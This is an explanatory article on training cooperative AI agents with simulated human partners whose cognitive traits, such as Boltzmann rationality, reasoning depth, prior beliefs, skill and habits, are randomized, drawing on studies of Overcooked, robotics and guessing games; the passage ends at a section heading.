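# Randomizing cognitive-model parameters to cover individual differences among human partners

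## What does it mean to randomize a simulated human partner?

Randomizing a simulated human partner is a method for training an artificial agent to cooperate with people it has never met. The designer writes a program that stands in for a person, gives it adjustable traits such as reaction speed or how far ahead it plans, and randomly draws new values for those traits in each round of practice. Over many rounds the agent works with a wide variety of simulated people, and the designer hopes that a real stranger will closely resemble one of them. Researchers have tried versions of this in cooperative video games, simulated robot caregiving and chat assistants.

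The agent is the system in training, and the partner is the human or program that works alongside it. Many simulated partners are cognitive models, whose behaviour follows from assumptions about how people perceive, reason and decide.

Designers simulate people because reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, takes more practice than a human volunteer would provide. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used about 100 million time steps to teach a robot arm to push a puck across a table. At roughly 25 actions a second, the physical arm would need more than six weeks of nonstop practice. A computing cluster simulated it in eight hours.

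### Training with one simulated person

In competitive games, designers often don't need a simulated human, because the agent can practise against copies of itself. This method, called self-play, works in Go partly because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. In a cooperative task, a partner's mistake hurts both players. If the agent takes a path that yields a reward of 8 when its partner responds perfectly and 1 otherwise, an ordinary human mistake produces the worst available result.

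In 2019 Carroll, Shah and colleagues showed in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that agents trained by self-play can coordinate badly with people. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but picked up rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they stuck to one direction of travel and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

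Carroll and colleagues' remedy was to train an agent with a model of a human player as its partner. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and built the model by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions without a theory of why people act as they do. In a study with 60 people, the resulting agent beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

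So one rough human model was better than none, but an agent can fit itself to the quirks of a single clone just as it can to the quirks of its own copies. In the same experiments, Carroll and colleagues split their recordings in half and made a clone from each half. When they gave a planning agent the first clone as its model of the partner and then paired it with the second, the agent got stuck in loops. Both clones came from the same pool of players in the same game, so they differed much less than two strangers would.

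Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, attribute this problem to incentives, since an agent trained with a single human model gets no reward for learning to cope with anyone else. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested training with several human models. Each one could be inaccurate, they argued, provided that together they covered the range of possible human behaviour. They called this a variant of domain randomization, a technique that roboticists were then using to transfer robots from simulation to the real world.

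### Domain randomization in robotics

Every simulator has errors, and a system trained in one can come to depend on them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, kept a crude simulator and varied its inaccuracies during training instead of building a better one.

The task was to find an object on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, the simulator drew new colours and patterns for all the surfaces, moved the lights, shifted the camera within a small box and scattered up to ten irrelevant objects. The images didn't look realistic, but the idea was that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". On 480 real photographs, the detectors located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, without having trained on any real images of the task. The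 error was lower on simulated images, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

Tobin and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the randomization. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving irrelevant objects out of training raised the average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. The detector therefore needed clutter in its training images to handle cluttered tables, and other kinds of variety weren't enough.

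Peng and colleagues did the same with physics. Their simulator had 95 adjustable quantities, including the friction of the puck, the mass of each part of the arm and the delay between actions. An agent that trained with all of them fixed failed all 10 of its attempts on the real robot. An agent that trained with randomization and had a memory of what had happened so far in the attempt succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts. These are small samples, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

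### How a person can take the place of friction

The technique carries over from pucks to people because, to the agent, a partner with a fixed way of behaving is part of the surroundings. Suppose the agent steps into a narrow corridor where its partner is standing. One partner steps back nine times out of ten, another only half the time. Changing the partner changes the agent's chance of a collision, much as changing the floor might change its chance of slipping.

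The general statement needs a little notation. Let $\theta$ be the partner type, meaning one complete setting of the simulated partner's traits, and let $h_\theta(b \mid s)$ be the probability that this partner takes action $b$ in situation $s$. Let $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the rule of the task, which gives the chance of each next situation $s'$ once the agent has done $a$ and the partner $b$. Averaging over what the partner might do gives

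$$P_\theta(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b h_\theta(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The partner now appears on the left-hand side only in the subscript. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem with an unknown parameter, just like pushing a puck with unknown friction. If the partner also reacts to earlier events, its memory becomes another hidden part of the situation, but the problem still reduces to a single-agent one.

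The same description fits conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user of a chat assistant as the rule that turns the assistant's last reply into the next state of the conversation. Knott and colleagues make the link to robotics explicit by describing a collection of cognitive models with different settings as domain randomization over the models' parameters.

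### The training loop

With a partner type in the place of friction, training runs as follows.

1. Draw a partner type $\theta$ from the sampling distribution $p(\theta)$, the probability distribution that the designer has chosen over traits.
2. Set up the simulated partner with those traits and keep them fixed until the episode ends.
3. Let the agent and the partner do the task together. The agent observes the situation, and often the partner's actions, but nobody tells it $\theta$.
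4. Adjust the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that choices which led to more reward become more likely.
5. Discard $\theta$ and go back to the first step.

The second step is easy to get wrong. *Physical AI (2026)*, a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the useful rule that each parameter should be redrawn on the timescale at which it really varies. Peng and colleagues drew the puck's mass once per episode and the sensor noise at every instant, because a puck's mass doesn't change during an episode. People also have some characteristics that change slowly and others that change quickly. If a designer redrew a partner's skill at every moment, the agent would always face the same erratic person of middling ability, and it couldn't use what it had seen of that person to predict what comes next.

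Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, separate differences between partners from variation within each partner. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft with a simulated partner who controls the side thrusters. Each partner has its own fixed average reaction delays and fixed sensitivity to changes in speed and tilt. Individual delays vary around the partner's average from one key press to the next.

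Their version of the loop also has a practical drawback because each new $\theta$ requires another training run. Every partner is a network that had to learn to fly under its own limitations, whereas a friction value in a physics engine can be changed without any training. The researchers therefore made 45 partners in advance and drew one at random for each episode.

What the loop maximizes is the average reward over partner types:

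$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\, h_\theta)}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \right]\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\tau$ is the course of one episode, $T$ is its length and $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$. The inner average is over the episodes that can occur with one type of partner. The outer average is over types, weighted by their probability under the designer's distribution. Peng and colleagues used the same objective but randomized the physics instead of the partner. The policy that maximizes it is the best response to the distribution as a whole, but need not be the best one for any single partner in it.

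Two other techniques also produce varied partners and are easily confused with this one. In the first, a designer trains several clones on the same recordings from different random starting weights, as Knott and colleagues did for some of their populations. The clones differ because of randomness in training, and the designer has no setting to make one slower or more short-sighted than another.

The other technique is other-play, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). It randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game so that the agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice that a stranger wouldn't share. In a game where both players must choose the same one of ten identical levers, for example, it shuffles the levers' labels. This varies which of several equivalent conventions the partner follows, but not the partner's abilities or ways of reasoning.

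### Where the analogy strains

Unlike friction, a person has goals, watches what the agent does and changes in response. Carroll and colleagues saw this in their kitchens, where people worked out that a self-play agent would stick to one route to the serving counter and kept out of its way. Their own agent had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation, and they suspected this was because people were compensating for the bad agents. Their clone couldn't adapt like that, so their agent had no chance to learn to make use of a partner who does. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and confine their claims to the first moments of working together.

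A simulated partner can include a rule for adapting, but then the designer has to know how people adapt to an agent that doesn't exist yet. Abeyruwan and Graesser (2022) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *i-Sim2Real*, where they taught a robot to keep a table-tennis rally going with a human. They started from a simple model of the player and alternated between simulation and real games, refining both the model and the robot each time.

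The other weak point is that some human parameters are hard to measure. Peng and colleagues knew that their puck weighed about 0.2 kg, and let the simulated one vary from 0.1 to 0.4 kg. Rationality can't be measured directly. The designer has to infer it from a person's choices, which requires first deciding what the person was trying to do. A cook who walks past the nearest pot may be careless, or may prefer the other pot. Reaction time is easier because laboratories have measured it for decades, and Simmons and colleagues give this as a reason for building their partners from delays and perceptual limits instead of hidden preferences.

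A designer also can't make up for poor measurements by drawing every parameter from a huge range. The arm can learn to push an oddly heavy puck, and tabletop textures don't have to be realistic, but simulated partners have to vary in recognizably human ways. Knott and colleagues point out that a population of partners who act at random is diverse, yet would probably teach an agent little about working with people unless the population were extremely large. A partner who always stands in front of the delivery counter can prevent the agent from earning any reward.

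He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) ran into several of these difficulties in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*. Their simulated robot has to scratch an itch for someone with limited movement, without knowing where the itch is. They found that methods that summarize the surroundings as a list of parameters did not work well here, although they work well for robots on their own. They were unsure how to describe a person's movements and preferences as such a list.

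### Average or robust, inside or outside

The objective above is an average, so it can hide a policy's failure with some partners. Suppose one policy earns 100 points with nine partner types out of ten and nothing with the tenth, while another earns 85 with all of them. If the types are equally common, the first scores higher, with an average of 90. That may be fine for a video game. For a caregiving robot, the tenth type is a patient whom the robot cannot help, and a designer might prefer an objective based on the worst case. Even in ordinary robotics, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, found that randomization could give inconsistent, below-par policies, which they blamed on drawing every setting equally often. Whether the agent should be good on average or tolerable with everyone is a decision about people, and a designer who keeps the average objective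 makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

Real people may not have to fall inside the randomized range. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning (2021)* points out that real photographs probably lie outside anything a randomized simulator can draw, because rendered images are inherently different from real ones. Tobin's detectors worked anyway. The "one more variation" idea is therefore better read as a hope that the remaining differences won't matter for the task.

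That hope is weaker with people. He and colleagues thought it likely that real users would fall outside any population they could simulate, so they trained on itches in three areas of the arm and tested on a fourth. Suh and colleagues' work on chat assistants shows what can happen when the family of simulated people is wrong to begin with. They trained one assistant with a language model playing the user, and in a study with 283 people it did no better than the assistant they had started from, winning 51% of comparisons. On a benchmark of real requests, giving the simulated user randomly drawn personalities, such as an impatient one, raised the win rate against the starting assistant to 61%, from 55% with the plainest role-play. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages reached 68% without any personas.

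## Which human traits can be varied, and how does each change behaviour?

In a cognitive model, each trait is a quantity in a formula or a procedure, so a designer can work out how changing it will affect behaviour before training any agent. Prompting a language model to act impatient, by contrast, doesn't specify how impatience changes behaviour. The main traits to vary in a cognitive model are how reliably the partner chooses, how far it thinks ahead, what it expects at the start and how skilfully it acts.

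### Rationality

The most common model of imperfect choice is the Boltzmann rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain. Let $Q(s,b)$ be the total reward that follows if the partner takes action $b$ in situation $s$. The partner then takes that action with probability

$$h_\beta(b \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b)\big)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b')\big)}.$$

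When the rationality coefficient $\beta$ is 0, the partner chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the partner comes closer to always taking the best action. If two options are worth 10 and 9, the partner takes the better one 52.5% of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.1, 73% at 1 and 99.3% at 5.

The same $\beta$ produces different numbers of mistakes in different situations, so it isn't an error rate. If a partner with a $\beta$ of 1 has one option worth 10 and nine worth 9, it picks the best one only 23% of the time. Large mistakes are also rarer than small ones. With options worth 10, 9 and 5, the same partner picks the 9 about 27% of the time and the 5 about 0.5% of the time.

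Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify using this formula over others. They consider a person who settles for "good enough" and loses a certain amount of reward on average. Many patterns of choice would lose exactly that amount. The Boltzmann rule is the most random of them, so it adds no further assumptions about which mistakes the person makes. Each average loss corresponds to exactly one $\beta$, so designers can set $\beta$ by choosing a loss, which is more intuitive. In the two-option example, a partner with a $\beta$ of 1 loses 0.27 points per choice on average.

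$\beta$ has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, since the formula contains only the product of the two. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the partner becomes much more reliable, although nothing about its $\beta$ has changed:

| $\beta$ | Options worth 10 and 9 | Options worth 100 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 5 | 99.3% | practically 100% |

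Adding the same amount to both options has no effect, so a choice between 110 and 109 is the same as one between 10 and 9.

Economists call the Boltzmann formula the logit model and have long known that $\beta$ and the rewards can't be estimated separately from choices. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that choices reveal only the product of the two, so analysts usually set the scale, $\beta$, to 1 and estimate the rest. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that once $\beta$ is fixed, a Boltzmann partner's behaviour determines the rewards, apart from adjustments that never alter its choices.

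Setting $\beta$ to 1 is harmless when the analyst is also estimating the rewards, but when the designer has already written the rewards for a task, it assumes how good people are at that task. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often set $\beta$ to 1 by leaving it out of the formula. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) had to set $\beta$ to 10 for Overcooked because simulated players with a lower value scored almost nothing.

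A person's $\beta$ probably also varies between situations. If it were constant, raising the stakes would make them more accurate, as in the right-hand column of the table. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, varied the stakes in simple two-player games and found little support for the logit model's predicted effects. $\beta$ probably depends on difficulty too. Ghosal and colleagues expect people to be more reliable when comparing two finished attempts at a task than when demonstrating it. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function $\beta(s)$, so that one simulated person can be reliable in some situations and erratic in others.

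### Reasoning depth

The Boltzmann rule assumes that the partner knows the value of each action, and it ignores the effort of working it out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) illustrate this limitation in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* using a walker in a maze. The walker goes to a blue star when that is the only reward and to an orange star when both are available. If the route to the orange star becomes harder to find without getting longer, the walker goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann rule can't reproduce this change because the orange star is worth as much as before.

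The planning horizon $d$, the number of moves a simulated partner looks ahead, can be varied. The partner considers every sequence of $d$ moves, roughly estimates how good each resulting position is, and favours the first move of the best sequence. In Jacob and colleagues' maze, the estimate depends on the distance to each exit and ignores the walls, so a walker with a horizon of 1 can head into a dead end because an exit lies just behind it. A walker with a horizon of 20 is more likely to find the way round. Increasing $d$ helps most where the move that looks best at first turns out badly, and makes hardly any difference in an open room.

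Jacob and colleagues call the amount of reasoning a person does before acting their inference budget. It is latent, meaning that an observer sees the moves but not the thinking behind them. Person $i$ draws a new budget for each decision from their own distribution $p_i(d)$, so their behaviour is a weighted mixture:

$$h_i(b \mid s) = \sum_d p_i(d)\, h_d(b \mid s).$$

Here $h_d$ is the behaviour of someone who always reasons for $d$ steps. A search that deepens one step at a time also produces the answers for all shallower depths, so a single run to the maximum depth gives every $h_d$ up to that depth. This avoids running a separate search for each budget, which would be slow.

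The method recovered the horizons of five simulated walkers (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20) almost perfectly from their routes. It predicted 44% of their next moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted $\beta$. This was a best case, because the walkers planned in the way the model assumed. For human chess players, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8% predicted by a rival model that varied how much players relied on their search over their first instincts. The inferred budgets still rose, as expected, with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

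#### Thinking about what others think

Reasoning depth can also mean the number of rounds of "I think that you think" that someone performs. In the standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People who don't think about the others pick at random, so their picks average 50. A player who expects that average should pick 33, and a player who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22.

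Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and a level-$k$ player assumes that everyone else is at level $k-1$. The level-$k$ guess is $50 \times (2/3)^k$, which shrinks towards 0 as $k$ grows. Most people who played games of this kind in Nagel's (1995) *Unraveling in Guessing Games* seemed to be around levels 1 and 2. Someone who reasons all the way to 0 will usually lose to them, so deeper reasoning doesn't always mean better play.

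Behaviour also does not change smoothly with depth. Suppose a level-0 walker keeps going when they meet someone in a narrow corridor. A level-1 walker expects this and steps aside. A level-2 walker expects the other person to step aside and keeps going, so a level-3 walker steps aside again. An agent trained only with level-1 and level-3 partners would therefore have two partners who do the same thing in this situation.

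The same recursion appears in language. In one colour game, a speaker describes one of three colour patches so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple". A speaker who considers how the listener will take the word may say "blue" if another patch is also purple. Jacob and colleagues applied their model to about 47,000 rounds between human players. The least successful pairs looked like purely literal speakers, and the more successful ones like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who reasoned more deeply. Accounting for this barely helped to predict which patch the speaker meant, with an accuracy of 84.0% against 83.3% for a model without any reasoning about the other person.

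### Prior expectations

Two partners who are equally rational and think equally far ahead can still act differently because they start with different beliefs. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) model this for the meanings of words in *From partners to populations*. For example, a doctor may use the phrase "sclerotic aorta" with a patient who has never heard it, and a sensible doctor allows for that possibility.

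In their model, each person assigns probabilities to the different dictionaries that the other might be using. If $\phi$ is one possible dictionary and $D$ is what has happened in the conversation so far, the person updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\phi \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \phi)\, P(\phi).$$

The designer can vary the prior $P(\phi)$ to change what the partner expects and how strongly. Suppose one partner is 55% sure that a made-up word means "square" and another is 95% sure, and the agent then uses the word in a way that is four times as likely if it means "circle". The first partner's confidence in "square" drops to 23% after this one use. The second partner's drops only to 83%, and it takes three such uses in total to bring it down to 23%. The agent can teach the first partner its own usage, but it may do better to adopt the second partner's.

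Weak priors also change how people speak. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, the speaker wants to indicate a square and has two words, each with a 55% chance of meaning "square" to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning "circle". Saying one word misleads the listener 45% of the time. Saying both misleads the listener only about 20% of the time, when both words mean "circle" to them. About half the time, the two words contradict each other and the listener learns nothing. So a cautious speaker begins with the longer phrase. Across 1,000 simulated pairs, speakers used about 1.5 words at first and about one by the end, once they had seen that the listener understood.

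Real speakers do much the same. Someone describing an abstract figure may start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after a few rounds, say only "martini". Hawkins and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark in which the listener was replaced after six rounds. The speakers went back to long descriptions, so they hadn't assumed that a stranger would share the shorthand. The model reproduces this with two layers of belief, one about the whole community and one about the current partner. It also includes a forgetting rate, which a designer could vary.

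Words are only one application. A partner may also arrive with expectations about which side people pass on, or who fetches the onions.

### Skill

Skill is how well a partner carries out its decisions. The simplest setting is an error rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that the partner takes a random action instead of the one it intended. A low $\beta$ also produces mistakes, but of a different kind. With the earlier options worth 10, 9 and 5 and an error rate of 30%, the partner takes the worst option 10% of the time, about twenty times as often as the Boltzmann partner with a $\beta$ of 1. An error rate is therefore a reasonable model of pressing the wrong key, while the Boltzmann rule is a better model of misjudging options of similar value.

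Slowness and pauses matter more than they might seem to. Laidlaw and Dragan found that most of the actions in recordings of people playing Overcooked were "stay", which means doing nothing. The game advances about every 0.15 seconds, which is faster than people make decisions. A simulated partner that acts at every step would therefore be faster than a person, and an agent trained with it might expect a real person to have the onions ready much too early.

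A partner can be slowed down with random pauses or a steady rhythm. Suppose it should act on only 40% of steps. If it pauses at random, ten moves take 25 steps on average, but often six more or six fewer. If it follows a steady rhythm of two actions every five steps, ten moves always take 25. An agent can therefore time a handover to the steady partner, but has to watch and wait for the random one. The spacecraft partners of Simmons and colleagues combine random pauses with a steady rhythm.

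### Habits and noise

A partner can be steady or unpredictable in any trait. For example, an agent might have to choose the same side as its partner, left or right, for ten rounds. In one simulation, the partner flips a coin each round. In another, half the partners always go left and the other half always go right. Partners go left 50% of the time on average in both simulations, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

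With a coin-flipper, the agent can't average more than 5 matches out of 10. With a partner from the second population, it guesses in the first round, sees what the partner does and copies that choice from then on, which gives 9.5 matches on average. An agent that had trained only with coin-flippers would have no reason to learn to watch its partner.

Randomizing $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule doesn't give partners habits. If the designer draws a new $\beta$ for each episode, each partner has a persistent level of reliability, but its mistakes are still independent of one another. The agent can learn how often a partner goes the wrong way round a table, but not that a partner always goes round the left side, because no Boltzmann partner does.

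Pooling data from many people can also hide persistent differences between them. Golman notes in *Homogeneity Bias* that most experimenters estimate a single logit parameter for a whole pool of players, although the players probably differ. Suppose half of them choose between our options worth 10 and 9 with a $\beta$ of 5, and the rest choose at random. The pool then picks the better option about 75% of the time, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 1.1, a value that describes neither group. When McKelvey and colleagues allowed for differences between players, their model fitted the data significantly better.

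### The Boltzmann policy distribution

Laidlaw and Dragan built a model of people who have habits. In their example, a commuter has three routes to work, of which B is the best, but takes route A four days in a row. Most people would predict A again on the fifth day, but the Boltzmann rule still predicts B, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones and the rewards haven't changed.

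The researchers' solution was to apply the exponential formula to policies instead of to separate actions or journeys. The simulated person chooses one complete way of behaving, $h$, and keeps it. The probability of each policy is

$$p(h) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(h)\big),$$

where $J(h)$ is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as before. But now each action is evidence about which policy the person has, and so about what they will do next. After four days on route A, most of the remaining probability belongs to policies that favour A.

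The formula also needs a starting weight for each policy, set before reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan chose weights that favour doing nearly the same thing each time a situation recurs. If the weights instead favoured mixing all the actions in every situation, the simulated people would have few habits. When Laidlaw and Dragan tried weights that favoured less consistent behaviour, the model predicted real players less well.

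There are far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate them. The network receives the current situation along with a list of random numbers $z$, 1,000 of them for Overcooked, and returns the probability of each action. Each list produces a different policy, and keeping the list fixed for an episode gives a simulated person with stable habits. If $q$ is the distribution of policies that the network generates, training maximizes

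$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\big[\beta\, J(h)\big] + \mathcal{H}(q).$$

The first term rewards policies that do well at the task. The second, the entropy of $q$, rewards variety, since otherwise the network could produce the same excellent policy every time. The space is too large to calculate this entropy directly, so a second network learns to distinguish the generated policies from ones drawn according to the starting weights, and the first network is penalized whenever the second can tell them apart. This method doesn't require recordings of people, as long as the designer knows what reward those people are pursuing.

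The researchers generated 50,000 policies, ran an episode with each, and trained another network to continue the resulting sequences so that it could predict a player's next move. The network could learn a new player's habits within a single game of about three minutes.

The policy distribution predicted real Overcooked players nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had learned from recordings of other people in the same kitchens. The ordinary Boltzmann rule did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. This comparison is a little unfair to the Boltzmann rule, because so many of the recorded actions were "stay" that even a model that ignored rewards did well by predicting "stay" most of the time. With those actions removed, the Boltzmann rule improved and the reward-free model did badly, but the policy distribution still beat both.

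Laidlaw and Dragan then used the distribution for domain randomization. In all three kitchens, the resulting agents cooperated better than agents trained with the ordinary Boltzmann rule. They came close to agents trained with a clone of human players, though not in every kitchen. The test partner was also a clone, so the result doesn't establish how well the agents would work with people.

Agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that couldn't, which is some evidence against the argument about habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are just harder to train. The test may also have given the agents few habits to remember, because a clone trained on many people at once tends to average out their individual habits. If half of those people always went left and the other half always went right, the clone would act much like someone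 who flips a coin each time.

The method helps designers by producing habits that nobody thought to list, but its 1,000 numbers have no labels, so there is no setting for slow reactions or shallow planning. In a simple apple-picking task with only two numbers, one turned out to control the route to the tree and the other the route back. The model also assumes that people are close to optimal, so it may not suit a task in which many people are beginners.

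### When different traits produce the same mistake

A single mistake can have many explanations. Suppose a cook carries an onion to a pot that is already full. The cook may be careless, with a low $\beta$, may have planned too few steps ahead to consider what would happen on arrival, or may have expected the agent to empty the pot in time.

Watching a cook for longer can show which trait led them to the wrong pot. A careless cook will usually go to the right pot next time. A short-sighted cook will repeat the mistake when the full pot is far away but not when it is close. A cook who wrongly expects the agent to empty pots will keep making the mistake until the agent has clearly shown that it doesn't. Researchers often lack such varied observations, and then their estimate of whichever trait the model includes tends to reflect the effects of the others too.

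$\beta$ is particularly prone to this. Ghosal and colleagues found that a Boltzmann model with a fitted $\beta$ could approximate many systematic biases unrelated to random error. That helped them learn what people were trying to achieve, but it is less useful for learning how people differ. When Jacob and colleagues fitted a Boltzmann model to their five maze-walkers, $\beta$ was about the same for all of them, although one planned a single step ahead and another planned twenty.

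Economists face a similar problem. Hess and Train (2017) warn that choice data can't separate differences in $\beta$ from other differences between people, although many published papers claim to have done so. In game theory, one relative of level-k reasoning assumes that each player believes the others are a mixture of shallower thinkers. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer proved in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* that this model is a special case of one in which people differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs and underestimate how strongly everyone else does. The same behaviour can therefore be described in terms of either reasoning depth or rationality.

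The cause of a partner's mistakes may not matter if the agent will only work in the task it trained on, because it only has to cope with the mistakes themselves. The cause matters more when the task changes. For example, a display of what is in each pot would help the short-sighted cook but do little for the careless one.

A designer who sets several traits at once can count the same human errors twice. Suppose the designer uses a model that plans perfectly to fit $\beta$ to recordings of people. The estimate will come out low, partly because real people don't plan perfectly. If the designer then also gives the simulated partners a short planning horizon, they will play worse than the people in the recordings.

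## Where do the ranges and the mix of traits come from?

After choosing which traits to vary, the designer has to set a range for each trait and decide how common each value in that range will be. The numbers can come from judgement, laboratory studies or recordings of people doing the task. Judgement costs the least and recordings the most, but any of the three can produce simulated partners who differ from one another in the wrong ways.

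### Setting the range by judgement

The simplest range is every value the formula allows. For an error rate, that is 0 to 100%. A partner at 100% only presses random keys, so the agent spends part of its training on partners unlike anyone it will meet. $\beta$ has no maximum, so the designer has to choose an upper limit without guidance from the formula.

Many designers choose the ranges and traits by judging what seems reasonable. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, studied a game in which a human protects one of six points in a computer network while a program attacks one of them. They assumed that a person is more sophisticated than a bot, so their model put the human at level 1 and the attacker at level 0. They don't claim that people really reason that way. Their 80 participants were more likely to choose the same point again after a successful defence than after a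 failure, a habit that the automated level-1 defender lacked. Judgement can therefore leave out a trait altogether, as well as get its range wrong.

#### Three ways to be uniform

Designers who don't know how common each value is often make all of them equally likely. That sounds neutral, but the result depends on how they write the trait down. Suppose the partner chooses between two options whose values differ by 1, so that it picks the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta})$. It errs more than 5% of the time whenever $\beta$ is below $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. A designer could draw $\beta$ itself uniformly, draw its logarithm uniformly, or draw the error rate uniformly and work out $\beta$ from that:

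| What is uniform | Partners who err more than 5% of the time | Partners who err less than once in 1,000 choices | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, from 0 to 20 | 15% | 65% | 3.5% |
| $\log \beta$, with $\beta$ from 0.1 to 20 | 64% | 20% | 21% |
| Error rate, from 0 to 50% | 90% | 0.2% | 25% |

In the first population, about two-thirds of the partners are practically perfect, because raising $\beta$ from 7 to 20 has almost no noticeable effect on their behavior. An agent that trains with them gets little practice with mistakes, even though the range looks wide. The logarithmic version also has a problem, because it can't start at 0 and the mix of partners depends on where it starts. Starting it at 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises the share of partners who err more than 5% of the time from 64% to 75%.

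It is safer to decide how often partners should err in a typical situation of the task, then find the $\beta$ that produces that error rate. The designer is still guessing the rate, but people can observe how often partners err.

### Borrowing numbers from the laboratory

Taking the ranges and the mix of traits from published experiments requires only reading them. For reasoning depth, the best-known figures come from *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004). In its model, level-0 players choose at random. Every other player knows the true proportions of the levels below their own and picks the best reply to that mixture.

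Camerer and colleagues reasoned that each extra step of thinking puts more strain on working memory, so fewer and fewer people take it. If the ratio of level-$k$ players to level-$(k-1)$ players shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, the shares follow a Poisson distribution:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^k}{k!}.$$

The only parameter is $\tau$, the average number of steps. When the researchers estimated it separately for 60 games, the median was 1.55 and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggested using 1.5 for new games.

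The average number of steps varies a lot between groups of people. In the number-guessing game described earlier, Camerer and colleagues estimated it at 1.0 for company chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a variant of the game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate, though only 14 people played for the higher amount.

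Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, fitted the same model to data from ten earlier studies and got a very different answer. They put $\tau$ between 0.51 and 0.59 with 99% probability, about a third of the recommended value. A designer who picked one number over the other would get a very different population:

| Steps of reasoning | Share if the average is 1.5 | Share if the average is 0.55 |
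|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 58% |
| 1 | 33% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 3 | 13% | 2% |
| 4 or more | 7% | under 1% |

An experiment by Rogers and colleagues suggests why. They had 74 students play 17 games and fitted one value of $\tau$ to nearly all of the data. When their model required everyone above level 0 to choose perfectly, $\tau$ came out at 0.53. Allowing Boltzmann-style noise in people's choices raised it to 1.57. In the first version, only level-0 players can make mistakes, so a thoughtful person who makes one is counted as level 0. This is probably also why Wright and Leyton-Brown's figure is so low.

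Camerer and colleagues also used the version without noise, but they mostly fitted one game or one set of games at a time. When they fitted a single $\tau$ to one set of 13 games, they got 0 until they dropped three games that the model couldn't explain.

An average of 1.5 steps is therefore appropriate only if the simulated partners also make noisy choices. Without that noise, they would look more competent than real people.

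#### How much rationality differs

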